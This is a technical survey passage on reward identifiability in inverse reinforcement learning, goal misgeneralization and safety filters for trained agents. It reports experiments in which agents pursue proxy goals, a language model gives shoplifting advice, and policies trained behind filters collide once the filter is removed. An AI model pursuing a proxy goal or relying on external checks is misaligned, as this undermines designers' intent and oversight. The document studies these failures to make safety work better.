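Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent behaves optimally and that the observer knows the environment. They characterize every reward function for which a given policy $\pi$ is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result compactly. The policy is optimal for a reward $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

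$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $R$ is a list with one reward per state, $I$ is the identity matrix, $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and $P_a$ is the table when it takes action $a$. The expression $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state under the policy. The inequality means that the agent would not do better on average in any state by choosing $a$ instead of the action its policy prescribes.

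Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes every behavior optimal. Suppose the corridor robot always walks right and stops at cell 7. A reward at cell 7 alone explains this, and so does a reward that increases with each cell. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, and they suggest heuristics for picking one candidate, such as the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. These heuristics add no evidence that the agent is pursuing the chosen reward.

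*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the zero-reward objection fails in maximum-entropy models, which assume that an agent acts as randomly as it can while still earning reward. With a constant reward such as zero, such an agent would move at random, so such a robot must have some preference if it moves steadily to the right.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under several such assumptions. They suppose that the environment has finitely many states, that the observer has unlimited data, and that she knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. One option is a Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes better actions with higher probability but sometimes takes worse ones. Its mistakes are informative, because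 a costly mistake is rarer than a cheap one. Even so, the observer cannot distinguish a reward $R_1$ from

$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state (zero to states that end the task). The agent receives a payment for entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run these payments cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they never change which policy is best.

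That ambiguity is harmless, but Skalse and colleagues identify two others that are not. If the observer sees only the agent's runs, the rewards in states the agent could not have reached could be anything. In the corridor, the parcel never moves during a training run, so the robot cannot reach the 30 states with the parcel in cells 2 to 6. Even if the observer knew how rational the robot was, no number of training runs would constrain its reward in those states.

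The other problem arises when the environment's dynamics change. An observer can learn from behavior only the average reward of an action over the states it can lead to. If training and deployment differ in where an action leads, then for any average reward in deployment, the observer can find a reward function that gives the action that average and still fits the training behavior perfectly. Suppose someone polishes the corridor floor, so that every move sometimes carries the robot two cells instead of one. The robot never slid in training, so its training behavior is consistent with any reward for sliding. As Skalse and colleagues note, this theorem applies only if rewards can depend on the state that an action leads to. It doesn't apply if the observer assumes a single reward for each state and action.

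They also show that the ambiguity usually doesn't matter if the observer only wants to reproduce the agent's behavior in the same environment. With most sources of data, optimizing any reward that fits the data produces optimal behavior there. The ambiguity becomes a problem in new environments, which is also where goal misgeneralization appears.

### When the agent may be irrational

All these results assume a known link between reward and action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an observer who knows the agent's policy $\pi$ and its environment perfectly, and who tries to split the policy into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever process turns a reward into a policy. Any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ is consistent with what the observer knows.

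"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" proves that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$. One such planner ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. So without an assumption about the planner, an agent's behavior doesn't rule out any reward function.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they find that absurd pairs score well. One such explanation of the door-seeking robot is that it wants nothing and has a planner that happens to output this policy. Another is that it receives a reward of 1 for exactly the action it takes in each state. A third is that the robot hates the door but always chooses the action that is worst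 by its own standards. This pair reverses both parts of the sensible explanation, so its program needs only two more minus signs. Further observation cannot refute it either, because it predicts the same actions as the sensible explanation in every possible environment.

They conclude that observers need what they call normative assumptions, such as an idea of what counts as roughly rational, which observers cannot get from observation alone. On this view, people can read one another's preferences because they share such assumptions.

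The argument about simplicity has a gap. Armstrong and Mindermann count two explanations as comparably simple if their lengths differ by no more than a constant, but a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. An explanation ten bits shorter than another is therefore 1,024 times as probable under that prior, so the sensible pair could still be much more probable than the alternatives. Whether it is depends on the programming language, and in some languages the perverse planner is shorter.

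Their result also matters less for predicting what a trained agent will do than for its original purpose. They were concerned with machines that infer a human's preferences and act on them, and such a machine would do terrible harm if it got the sign of those preferences wrong. For predicting where the robot will go, either the sensible pair or the reversed one will do, since both predict that it will walk to the door. The difference could matter in practice if later training improved the planner but left the reward unchanged, because a robot with the reversed reward would then start to avoid the door. For a fixed policy, the worrying ambiguity is between goals that predict different actions in some situations, like the parcel and the door.

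### Simplicity and wider testing

Simplicity helps choose between the parcel and the door as the robot's goal, but it favors the one the designers did not intend. "Walk right until cell 7" requires only the robot's own position, while "walk to the parcel" also requires the parcel's. An observer who saw the four training states and applied Occam's razor would guess that the robot had learned to walk right. She might well be correct, in which case the training would have failed. A preference for simple explanations can improve predictions about what an agent has learned, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned what the designers intended.

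The theorems of Skalse and colleagues let the reward in each state vary independently, so a robot might want parcels in cell 7 and want to avoid them in cell 3. Hardly anyone would take such a goal seriously. Assuming that goals concern recognizable things, such as parcels, doors and directions, leaves an observer with only a few candidates. But training failed to distinguish between these candidates, because the parcel always lay beside the door.

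Behavior in other environments is much better evidence. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that no experiment could remove from ambiguity that remains because the observer has watched the agent in too few environments. The first kind arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes an optimal agent's behavior, so it doesn't matter that the observer can't detect it. They illustrate the second kind with an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a location $x$. The agent may value only $x$, or it may also value a location $y$ that it passes on the way. The observer can find out which by rearranging the walls so that $x$ is far away and $y$ is close.

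An experimenter who can redesign the environment at will can provably recover an agent's whole reward function, up to scale and an added constant, as precisely as she likes. She first offers the agent direct choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Then, for every other state, she offers a choice between staying there and a lottery over the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The number of environments she needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. A single environment can reveal very little. In simulated mazes of 100 cells, with one cell worth 10 and five worth 1, the best estimate from a single maze had an error of more than 5 for some cell.

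Behavior can therefore reveal a goal in some cases. If an agent is optimal in every environment and keeps the same reward function throughout, enough well-chosen experiments will identify that function. Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for an experimenter to have such complete control over the environment, and they also study experimenters with a limited choice of environments. Optimality is also a strong assumption, particularly for a trained network in an environment unlike those it was trained in. If the corridor robot fails to fetch a parcel from cell 2, it may be pursuing the door, or it may never have learned to turn around.

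A few good experiments often distinguish goals better than a great deal of further data. Moving the parcel to cell 2 once separates "parcel" from "door", while a million more runs with the parcel at cell 7 would not. Skalse and colleagues expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity, since most sources of data from a single environment leave similar gaps. New constraints can also separate goals, because rewards that explain the same behavior may lead to different policies under a new constraint, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*. If the experimenter closes off $x$ in the maze, an agent that also values $y$ will stop at $y$, but an agent that values only $x$ has no reason to.

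Experiments that offer an agent a reward for violating a constraint cannot show that it treats the constraint as absolute. If the agent refuses a forbidden route with a reward of 100 and takes a safe route with a reward of 8, it either treats the constraint as absolute or counts a violation as a loss of at least 92. Refusing a larger reward would raise this lower bound, but any finite reward leaves both explanations open. A bound is enough for many purposes, provided the engineers know that no reward in deployment will exceed the ones they tested. They also have to run the experiment without the filter, presumably in a simulator, because a filter that blocks the forbidden route would prevent them from observing the agent's choice.

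## Can training under constraints still produce the wrong goal?

Even if a safety proof does not determine an agent's goal, training might still produce the intended one nearly every time. Experiments from 2022 showed that ordinary training sometimes fails to produce the intended goal even when the reward is correct, and a theorem from 2025 gives conditions under which a policy with the wrong goal looks almost perfect in training. Neither involved a safety filter, but a short argument extends the theorem to agents trained with one.

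### The experiments of 2022

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They used games from Procgen, a collection that generates levels at random so that agents cannot memorize a route. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of the level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

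In the experiment suggesting that the agent had learned to "move right" rather than "reach the wall", the wall was permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The learning algorithm also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and a visible coin did not noticeably change them. The same training process therefore produced two different proxies, one in the agent's behavior and one in its value estimates.

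When the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. Varying the cheese's position in the maze was less effective. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

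They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. The reward had never distinguished color from shape, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers intended.

In another maze, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler or come up more often than the intended goal, as picking up keys does.

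Shah and colleagues added cases in which no one rearranged the environment. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it eats and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but each destroy one monster. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always around, and then let it run for 200 steps. During the longer run, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and it ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

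In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left. It learns continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. Its growing skill had put it in situations unlike those that shaped its behavior. In a version where trees could not grow back from zero, it cut them all down and could never recover.

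Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions with exactly two unknown variables, whose values it had to ask the user for. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" They also discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative even when that was harmful. But its raters had been told to put helpfulness first during training, so the reward may have favored such answers, in which case this would not be goal misgeneralization.

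These results show that the failure happens, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The agent that followed a misleading partner is better evidence on this point because its developers had built it for other purposes. None of the experiments imposed a separate safety constraint.

### A policy that is almost optimal and wrong

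Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe mathematically what these cases have in common. Their environment comes in many versions, called levels, which may differ in the layout of a maze or the position of the cheese. Training and deployment draw levels at random from different distributions. The intended goal $R$ and the proxy goal $\tilde R$ are both reward functions, scaled so that the total discounted reward from any run lies between 0 and 1.

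A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that maximizes the proxy reward earns an intended reward more than $C$ below the maximum. In this setting, a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are not distinguishing at all.

Training rarely finds the very best policy, so the paper treats the optimizer as having a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Any policy whose average reward over the training levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum counts as approximately optimal. Their Theorem 1 concerns the case $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. It establishes that some policy then has all of these properties:

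- it is approximately optimal for the intended goal in training;
- it is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment;
- its intended reward in deployment is more than $\beta C$ below the maximum.

The proof constructs such a policy. In each non-distinguishing level, it picks any behavior that is best for the proxy, which by definition costs nothing under the intended goal. In each distinguishing level, it picks a proxy-optimal behavior that falls short by more than $C$. If $d_{\text{train}}$ and $d_{\text{deploy}}$ are the average shortfalls over the distinguishing levels, then

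$$\text{shortfall in training} = \alpha\, d_{\text{train}} \le \alpha \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{shortfall in deployment} = \beta\, d_{\text{deploy}} > \beta C.$$

The first line of inequalities holds because no shortfall can exceed 1.

Suppose the corridor robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the parcel, with no discounting, and an engineer accepts any policy within a tolerance of 0.01, or 1% of the maximum reward. The parcel lies at cell 7, beside the red door, in 99% of training episodes and at cell 2 in the other 1%. A robot that pursues the parcel averages 1.00 and one that pursues the door averages 0.99, so the engineer might get either. If half the parcels in deployment lie at cell 2, the door-seeking robot averages 0.50.

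The theorem assumes finite numbers of levels, states and actions. It also assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so that its behavior can differ between levels as the proof requires. Most importantly, the theorem shows only what is possible. Training might instead produce a robot that pursues the parcel and drops one in a hundred, which is equally good by the same measure. Which policy emerges depends on what the network learns most easily, which the paper deliberately does not model.

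If no training level is distinguishing ($\alpha = 0$), the theorem holds even for $\varepsilon = 0$. Even a perfect optimizer could then return the proxy-seeking policy, because that policy is exactly optimal in training. This was true of CoinRun before the researchers moved any coins.

When $\alpha$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the theorem no longer applies, but the proxy may still survive if mistakes are minor, because only the product $\alpha\, d_{\text{train}}$ has to stay within the tolerance. If pursuing the door delayed the robot and lost it 0.1 per distinguishing episode, a 10% share of such episodes would lower its average by only 0.01. So there is no single safe share. Random coins in 2% of levels were enough in CoinRun, while standard training needed about 10% in two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three test environments.

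### The theorem behind a filter

The conclusion that follows is an inference from the two results. Neither paper draws it, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not discuss safety filters and Oh and colleagues do not discuss proxy goals.

We can treat the filter as part of the environment in every level, as Oh and colleagues do, and compute rewards for both the intended goal and the proxy goal from the executed actions. If the original environment has finitely many levels, states and actions, so does the filtered one. Every run with the filter is also a possible run of the original environment with the same rewards, so total rewards still lie between 0 and 1. All the conditions of Theorem 1 therefore hold, provided that levels are classified as distinguishing or non-distinguishing with the filter in place. If the share of distinguishing levels is then at most $\varepsilon$, some task policy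 is approximately optimal in training and pursues the proxy goal in deployment. If the filter is correct, that policy's executed behavior never violates the constraint.

Filtering alone thus does not exclude goal misgeneralization. The argument gives no reason to think that a filter makes it more likely.

As in Oh and colleagues' theorem, the filter must not change over time. For shields that replace unsafe actions, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) explains that the probabilities of choosing each substitute must stay constant. A filter with memory also fits, as long as the state includes the contents of that memory. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) sets up its shielded environment this way, adding a history and a remaining safety budget to each state, and leaves the original reward unchanged. Such additions can make the number of states infinite,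 which Theorem 1 does not cover as written. The construction in the proof seems to need only that every level has a best policy of the required kind, so it would probably still work in many of these cases.

Theorem 1 is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues because the two measure near-optimality differently. Oh and colleagues prove near-optimality behind a perfect filter, which might seem to imply that the robot would fetch the parcel. However, their theorem requires the task policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value from every certified state. In the corridor, the door-seeking robot fails this condition because it falls short by 1 from the certified state where it is in cell 4 and the parcel is in cell 2, so their conclusion does not apply to it. Theorem 1 requires only a good average over training levels, which is also what engineers usually look at.

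If training produced a policy that was near-optimal from every certified state, goal misgeneralization could not cause a large loss of reward from any of those states. But a high average score in training cannot show that the policy is good in certified states where it never trained. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also argues that training with its shield yields cumulative reward close to optimal. That result is useful for judging how much reward is lost by enforcing safety, but when levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior are rare, a policy that pursues the proxy can also come close to optimal.

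### Hazards the agent never meets

A filter changes what happens in a level, so it can change whether the level is distinguishing. Shah and colleagues ran Tree Gridworld without a filter. Their agent eventually learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained, because it had earned almost no reward for a long time after deforestation. Suppose a filter had blocked all chopping whenever six or fewer trees remained, from the start of training. The agent could not have depleted the forest and learned from the lost reward. An agent with the goal of chopping as fast as possible would then have earned about as much as one with the goal of chopping sustainably.

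For this pair of goals, the filter removes from training almost every situation that would distinguish them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same mechanism for safety itself. A standard shield blocks unsafe actions, so the agent never receives the negative rewards that would teach it to avoid them. In most of the paper's experiments, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely than those trained without one.

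A cost budget works differently because it lets the agent make mistakes. If the designers charged a cost for every step with fewer than six trees standing, an agent that chopped as fast as possible would soon accumulate a large cost, which would count against the unwanted goal throughout training. So a constraint can rule out some proxies, depending on how the designers enforce it. No published experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of enforcement in this respect.

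The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose that pursuing a proxy causes one violation in 1% of training levels and is otherwise harmless. With a penalty weight of 1, this lowers the average score by 0.01, which a tolerance of 0.01 would allow. With a weight of 10, it lowers the score by 0.1, and the policy no longer counts as approximately optimal, assuming the optimizer is as precise as before. Heavy penalties can therefore rule out proxies that rarely cause violations. They have no effect on proxies that never cause them, such as the door-seeking robot's, which would incur a penalty of zero at any weight.

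### Proxies for danger

Safety constraints, like rewards, can teach an agent something other than what the designers meant. Suppose a cleaning robot is trained under a constraint against driving onto wet floors, in a building where a yellow sign always stands on a wet floor. If the robot learned to avoid yellow signs instead of wet floors, it would still satisfy the constraint and pass every safety test in that building, but it could drive onto a wet floor that had no sign.

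In principle this is ordinary goal misgeneralization, with the combined reward $r - \lambda c$ as the training reward. It is more worrying in practice because the part of the reward that misgeneralizes is the part meant to keep the robot safe. The agent may also learn less from costs as training goes on. Once it has learned to meet its budget, it rarely incurs costs, so it gets few further corrections to what it has learned about danger.

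Monster Gridworld is the closest published case. The penalty for being caught was correct, and the agent responded by gathering protection, which was sensible while there were monsters about, but it continued after the danger had passed. Because the agent was too cautious, it collected fewer apples but was no less safe. A proxy for danger could just as easily make an agent too incautious, as with the yellow signs. Filters have a clear advantage over costs here, because a filter with a correct model would keep the cleaning robot off wet floors whatever it had learned to avoid.

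### Safer exploration and wider training

The best reason to expect constraints to help with goals is that they allow broader training, which was the remedy that worked in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld. A filter lets an agent train in places where it would otherwise do damage. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a slippery area to a goal without sliding into lava. Agents with shields set to risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high reward early and had few accidents. An agent without a shield also learned the task reasonably well, but it kept sliding into the lava throughout training. Few engineers would let that agent practice in a real factory, so the choice there may be between varied training with a filter and narrow training without one.

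*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the environment's probabilities are unknown, reducing violations in training requires more conservative exploration, so the agent may never discover a faster or even a safer route. How much this matters for the agent's goals depends on what the filter blocks. A filter that blocks only the stairwell leaves every parcel position in the corridor available for training. A filter that kept the robot out of cells 2 and 3 as a precaution would also prevent it from learning to fetch parcels there, and those parcels are the ones that reveal whether it is pursuing the door.

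More varied training levels help only if some of them reward the intended goal but not the wrong one. Procgen's levels already differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, and the CoinRun agent could handle new ones. It still learned the wrong goal because the coin's position never varied. Designers have to know, or guess, which features to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to automate part of this by choosing training levels in which the agent falls far short of the best possible reward.

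### Robust training and the ranking of actions

Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the stronger claim that training for safety can itself distort what an agent values. Korkmaz studies certified adversarial training, which aims to ensure that small changes to an agent's input, such as faint noise in an image, cannot change its action. This guarantee concerns perception and does not restrict which states the agent may enter.

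The agents in question estimate a value $Q(s, a)$ for each action, meaning the total reward they can expect if they take action $a$ in state $s$ and act as well as possible afterwards. They then choose the action with the highest value, $a^*$. Robust training adds a penalty to the usual training loss for each state $s$,

$$\max_{\hat s}\; \max_{a \ne a^*} \left[\, Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*) \,\right],$$

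where $\hat s$ ranges over all inputs within a small distance of $s$. The penalty is smallest when the best action is far ahead of its strongest rival. Korkmaz constructs a small decision problem with two states and three actions in which the training loss can be lower for wrong estimates than for correct ones. The wrong estimates exaggerate the value of the best action and push its strongest rival down to third place. The agent still picks the right action, but it has the other two in the wrong order.

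To look for this effect in practice, Korkmaz trained agents on three Atari games and forced them to take their second-ranked action in a random share of states, then repeated the test with their lowest-ranked action. If an agent ranks its actions correctly, the lowest-ranked one should reduce its score more. The figures below show the lost score as a fraction of the maximum possible loss, averaged over shares of states from 0% to 100%.

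| Game | Standard training, second-ranked action | Standard training, lowest-ranked action | Robust training, second-ranked action | Robust training, lowest-ranked action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

In all three games, the robustly trained agents lost more when they took the action they ranked second than when they took the one they ranked worst. Agents with standard training had the order right, though only barely in Freeway. Korkmaz reports in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that another robust training method also produced less accurate rankings.

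Korkmaz describes this as a trade-off between safety and alignment, but uses "misaligned values" to mean inaccurate estimates of future reward. Agents trained either way earned similar scores without interference, and Korkmaz did not test whether either kind pursued a proxy goal in new situations, so the results don't show that robust training produces the wrong goal. But they show that a safety method can degrade an agent's reward estimates while leaving its behavior almost unchanged, which would mislead anyone who inferred the agent's preferences from those estimates.

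Inaccurate rankings could also lead a robustly trained agent to choose badly when it acts behind a shield. A shield that offers only permitted actions sometimes removes the agent's first choice, and the agent must then take a lower-ranked one. Korkmaz did not combine robust training with shielding, so this remains a conjecture.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains an agent behind a shield and then tests it for a proxy goal, though failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Studies of shielding usually compare reward and violations with and without the shield, as Pranger and Könighofer do. Studies of goal misgeneralization move the coin or the cheese but don't use a shield.

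CoinRun would suit such an experiment. Researchers could build a filter that blocks any move leading to certain death, and train some agents with it and some without. The coin would be at the end of the level in 100%, 99%, 98% or 90% of an agent's training levels, and placed at random in the test. Langosco and colleagues already counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that reached the end of the level without the coin. A good filter should prevent most deaths. If the filter doesn't affect the goal that agents learn, those trained with the coin always at the end should still run past it in the test, and more of them should reach the end without it because more survive.

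## Does the agent learn to be safe, or only the agent with its filter?

Moving the coin would test whether an agent trained behind a filter has learned the right task. Several research groups have run a simpler test, in which they train an agent behind a filter and then remove the filter to see whether the agent has learned any caution of its own. The guarantees for filters don't cover what the agent has learned, since they apply only to the executed policy.

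### How corrections hide mistakes

A filter spares an agent the penalties that would teach it caution, and it can also make an unsafe proposal as rewarding as a safe one. When the corridor robot proposes "left" in cell 2 and the filter substitutes "right", the robot earns what it would have earned by proposing "right" itself. The two proposals therefore have the same value, $Q(2, \text{left}) = Q(2, \text{right})$, and training does not favor either.

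*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Such a filter maps many unsafe actions to the same substitute, which the paper calls action aliasing. A drone that proposes to fly slightly too fast and one that proposes full throttle may both end up flying at the speed limit, with the same reward.

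Training does discourage an unsafe proposal if the filter's substitute action reduces the agent's reward. If the filter parked the robot for a minute whenever it proposed "left" in cell 2, the robot would soon learn not to propose it. An agent may therefore learn the least caution from a filter that interferes as little as possible.

What the agent learns also depends on what the learning algorithm records, and Krasowski and colleagues describe several options. If the algorithm records the robot's proposed action with the outcome, it credits "left" with the good result of moving right. If it records the executed action, it assigns the credit correctly, but it gets no example of "left" in cell 2 and has to estimate that action's value without one. The algorithm can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects the agent, which improved training in their experiments.

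### A drone with and without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a policy can come to depend on its filter. They simulated a small quadrotor that had five seconds to fly a figure-eight. At each of 250 steps it earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on its distance from its target position, so a perfect flight would score 250. The quadrotor had to stay within limits on its position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation. A predictive filter predicted the flight 20 steps ahead and changed unsafe actions as little as possible to keep the quadrotor within those limits.

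In the filtered training runs, the reward included a correction penalty:

$$r_t - w\,\lVert a_t - \phi(s_t, a_t) \rVert^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the proposed action, $\phi(s_t, a_t)$ is the action the filter executes, and $w$ is the penalty weight. The comparison policies trained without a filter and paid a fixed penalty for each step that violated a limit. The scores below leave out all penalties. They are averages over five training runs and 100 starting states.

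| Training | Penalty | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a filter | 0 per violation | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Without a filter | 0.01 per violation | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| Without a filter | 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Without a filter | 1 per violation | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Behind the filter | $w = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Behind the filter | $w = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
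| Behind the filter | $w = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Behind the filter | $w = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weight of 1, the policy scored highest of all with its filter on, but it lost most of that score when the filter was removed. Its unfiltered score of 31.2 is what a drone would get by staying about a meter off target for the whole flight. With a weight of 10, the average score was the same with and without the filter, but the standard deviation was 14.0 with it and 50.0 without it, so some of the unfiltered flights probably went badly.

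The score measures only how well the drone follows its path, so the equal scores at a weight of 10 also don't mean equal safety. The path extends slightly beyond the permitted space, which is presumably one reason the policies trained without a filter scored higher with the filter off. No policy violated the limits with the filter on, and every approach violated them with it off, although larger penalties led to fewer violations.

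In theory, any positive weight on the penalty should be enough, because whenever the filter would change a proposal, the agent could propose the filter's substitute itself and produce the same movement without the penalty. An optimal policy would therefore never need correcting. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make essentially this argument, but they warn that training may not reach such a policy. At a weight of 0.1, a policy that relies heavily on the filter loses little reward, and an imperfect optimizer may never remove that reliance.

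The experiment doesn't fully isolate the filter's effect, because the filtered runs also started only from states that the filter could certify. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew real drones but report no scores for real flights without the filter. At low weights, the simulated drone mainly lost skill, and nothing suggests that it was competently pursuing some other goal.

### Robots that arrive but collide

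A more recent experiment produced a failure that looks much more like goal misgeneralization. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) simulated teams of robots crossing an arena with obstacles. They wanted to remove the filter because it needs every robot's state and proposed action, and with 20 robots its computation takes a third of the time available for each control step.

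They trained three robots behind the filter with SAC, the standard algorithm that Oh and colleagues also used. Without the filter, every robot reached its destination, but there was a collision in 98.3% of episodes. The reward took collisions into account, but the filter was there to prevent them during training, so that part of the reward can't have had much effect.

The robots' behavior fits the goal "reach the destination" much better than "reach the destination without colliding". By Langosco and colleagues' definition, this would be goal misgeneralization if the collision penalty were large enough to make the total reward low. But the robots may instead have learned something false about steering. In training, a robot that steered straight at an obstacle always went around it, because the filter corrected its course. An agent that cared about collisions but had learned from this that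 steering at obstacles is safe would crash just as often. The collision rate therefore can't show whether the failure comes from a wrong goal or from wrong expectations about what the agent's actions do.

Gadipudi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that learns only from the actions the robots executed, so it never credits an unsafe proposal with a safe result. For the second, imitation, the researchers generated artificial states in which robots were close to, and moving toward, obstacles or one another. A simple controller proposed an action in each state, the filter corrected it, and the policy learned to copy the corrected action. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision after the researchers removed the filter. All policies trained in teams of three.

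| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and imitation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning and imitation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Imitation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

Learning from executed actions removed most collisions in the familiar setting but none in the crowded one. Filtered training contains few near-collisions, so the policy lacked the experience of handling them that imitation supplied.

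The combined method had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes with one or three robots that sensed only their surroundings. This is good evidence that the average collision rate in similar scenes is below about 0.2%. The method also completed 17 of 18 flights on small real quadrotors without contact.

Penalties worked less well in this study. CBF-RL, an existing method, penalizes corrections and adds a reward term based on the filter's safety condition. With three robots and four obstacles, it reduced SAC's collision rate from 98.3% to 44.0%, but only 11.4% of the robots reached their destinations.

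Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on the unfiltered policy. Their filter uses a control barrier function $h$, here a robot's distance from its safety margin around an obstacle (negative once it has crossed the margin), and lets the robot approach no faster than $\kappa h$ for some constant $\kappa$. If the robot starts outside the margin and the policy never exceeds the permitted speed by more than $\bar\nu$, then

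$$h(s_t) \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\kappa}$$

at every step. With $\kappa = 2$ per second and an excess of at most 0.1 meters per second, the robot can go no more than 5 centimeters past its margin. Small errors don't accumulate, because the rule requires a robot that has crossed the margin to retreat, and to retreat faster the further in it is. The bound applies to robots whose policy sets their velocity directly. For robots controlled through acceleration, like those in the table, the researchers rely on measurements.

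### Charging for violations that never happened

A correction penalty depends on how much the filter changed the action, which can be a poor guide to how dangerous the proposed action was. A slight steering correction that may prevent a fall at a cliff edge would draw a smaller penalty than a large correction in an open field that may prevent nothing serious. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm, S-3PO, that penalizes the policy for the danger its proposed action would have caused.

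Let $D(s)$ be a danger score that is positive when a state is unsafe, and let $f(s, a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The "imaginary cost" of a proposal is

$$D(f(s, a)) - D(f(s, \phi(s, a))),$$

the danger after the proposed action minus the danger after the filter's substitute. A simulator computes the first term, since the proposed action never happens. If the stairwell has a danger score of 1 and all other cells have a score of 0, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for proposing "left" in cell 2, even though it moves safely to cell 3. S-3PO doesn't subtract this cost from the reward. It treats it as a constraint, and trains the policy to bring the expected value of the highest imaginary cost in an episode down to zero.

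This aim rests on an equivalence lemma. For a given policy and a safe starting state, the following two conditions are equivalent:

- with the filter, the imaginary cost is never positive;
- without the filter, the system never becomes unsafe.

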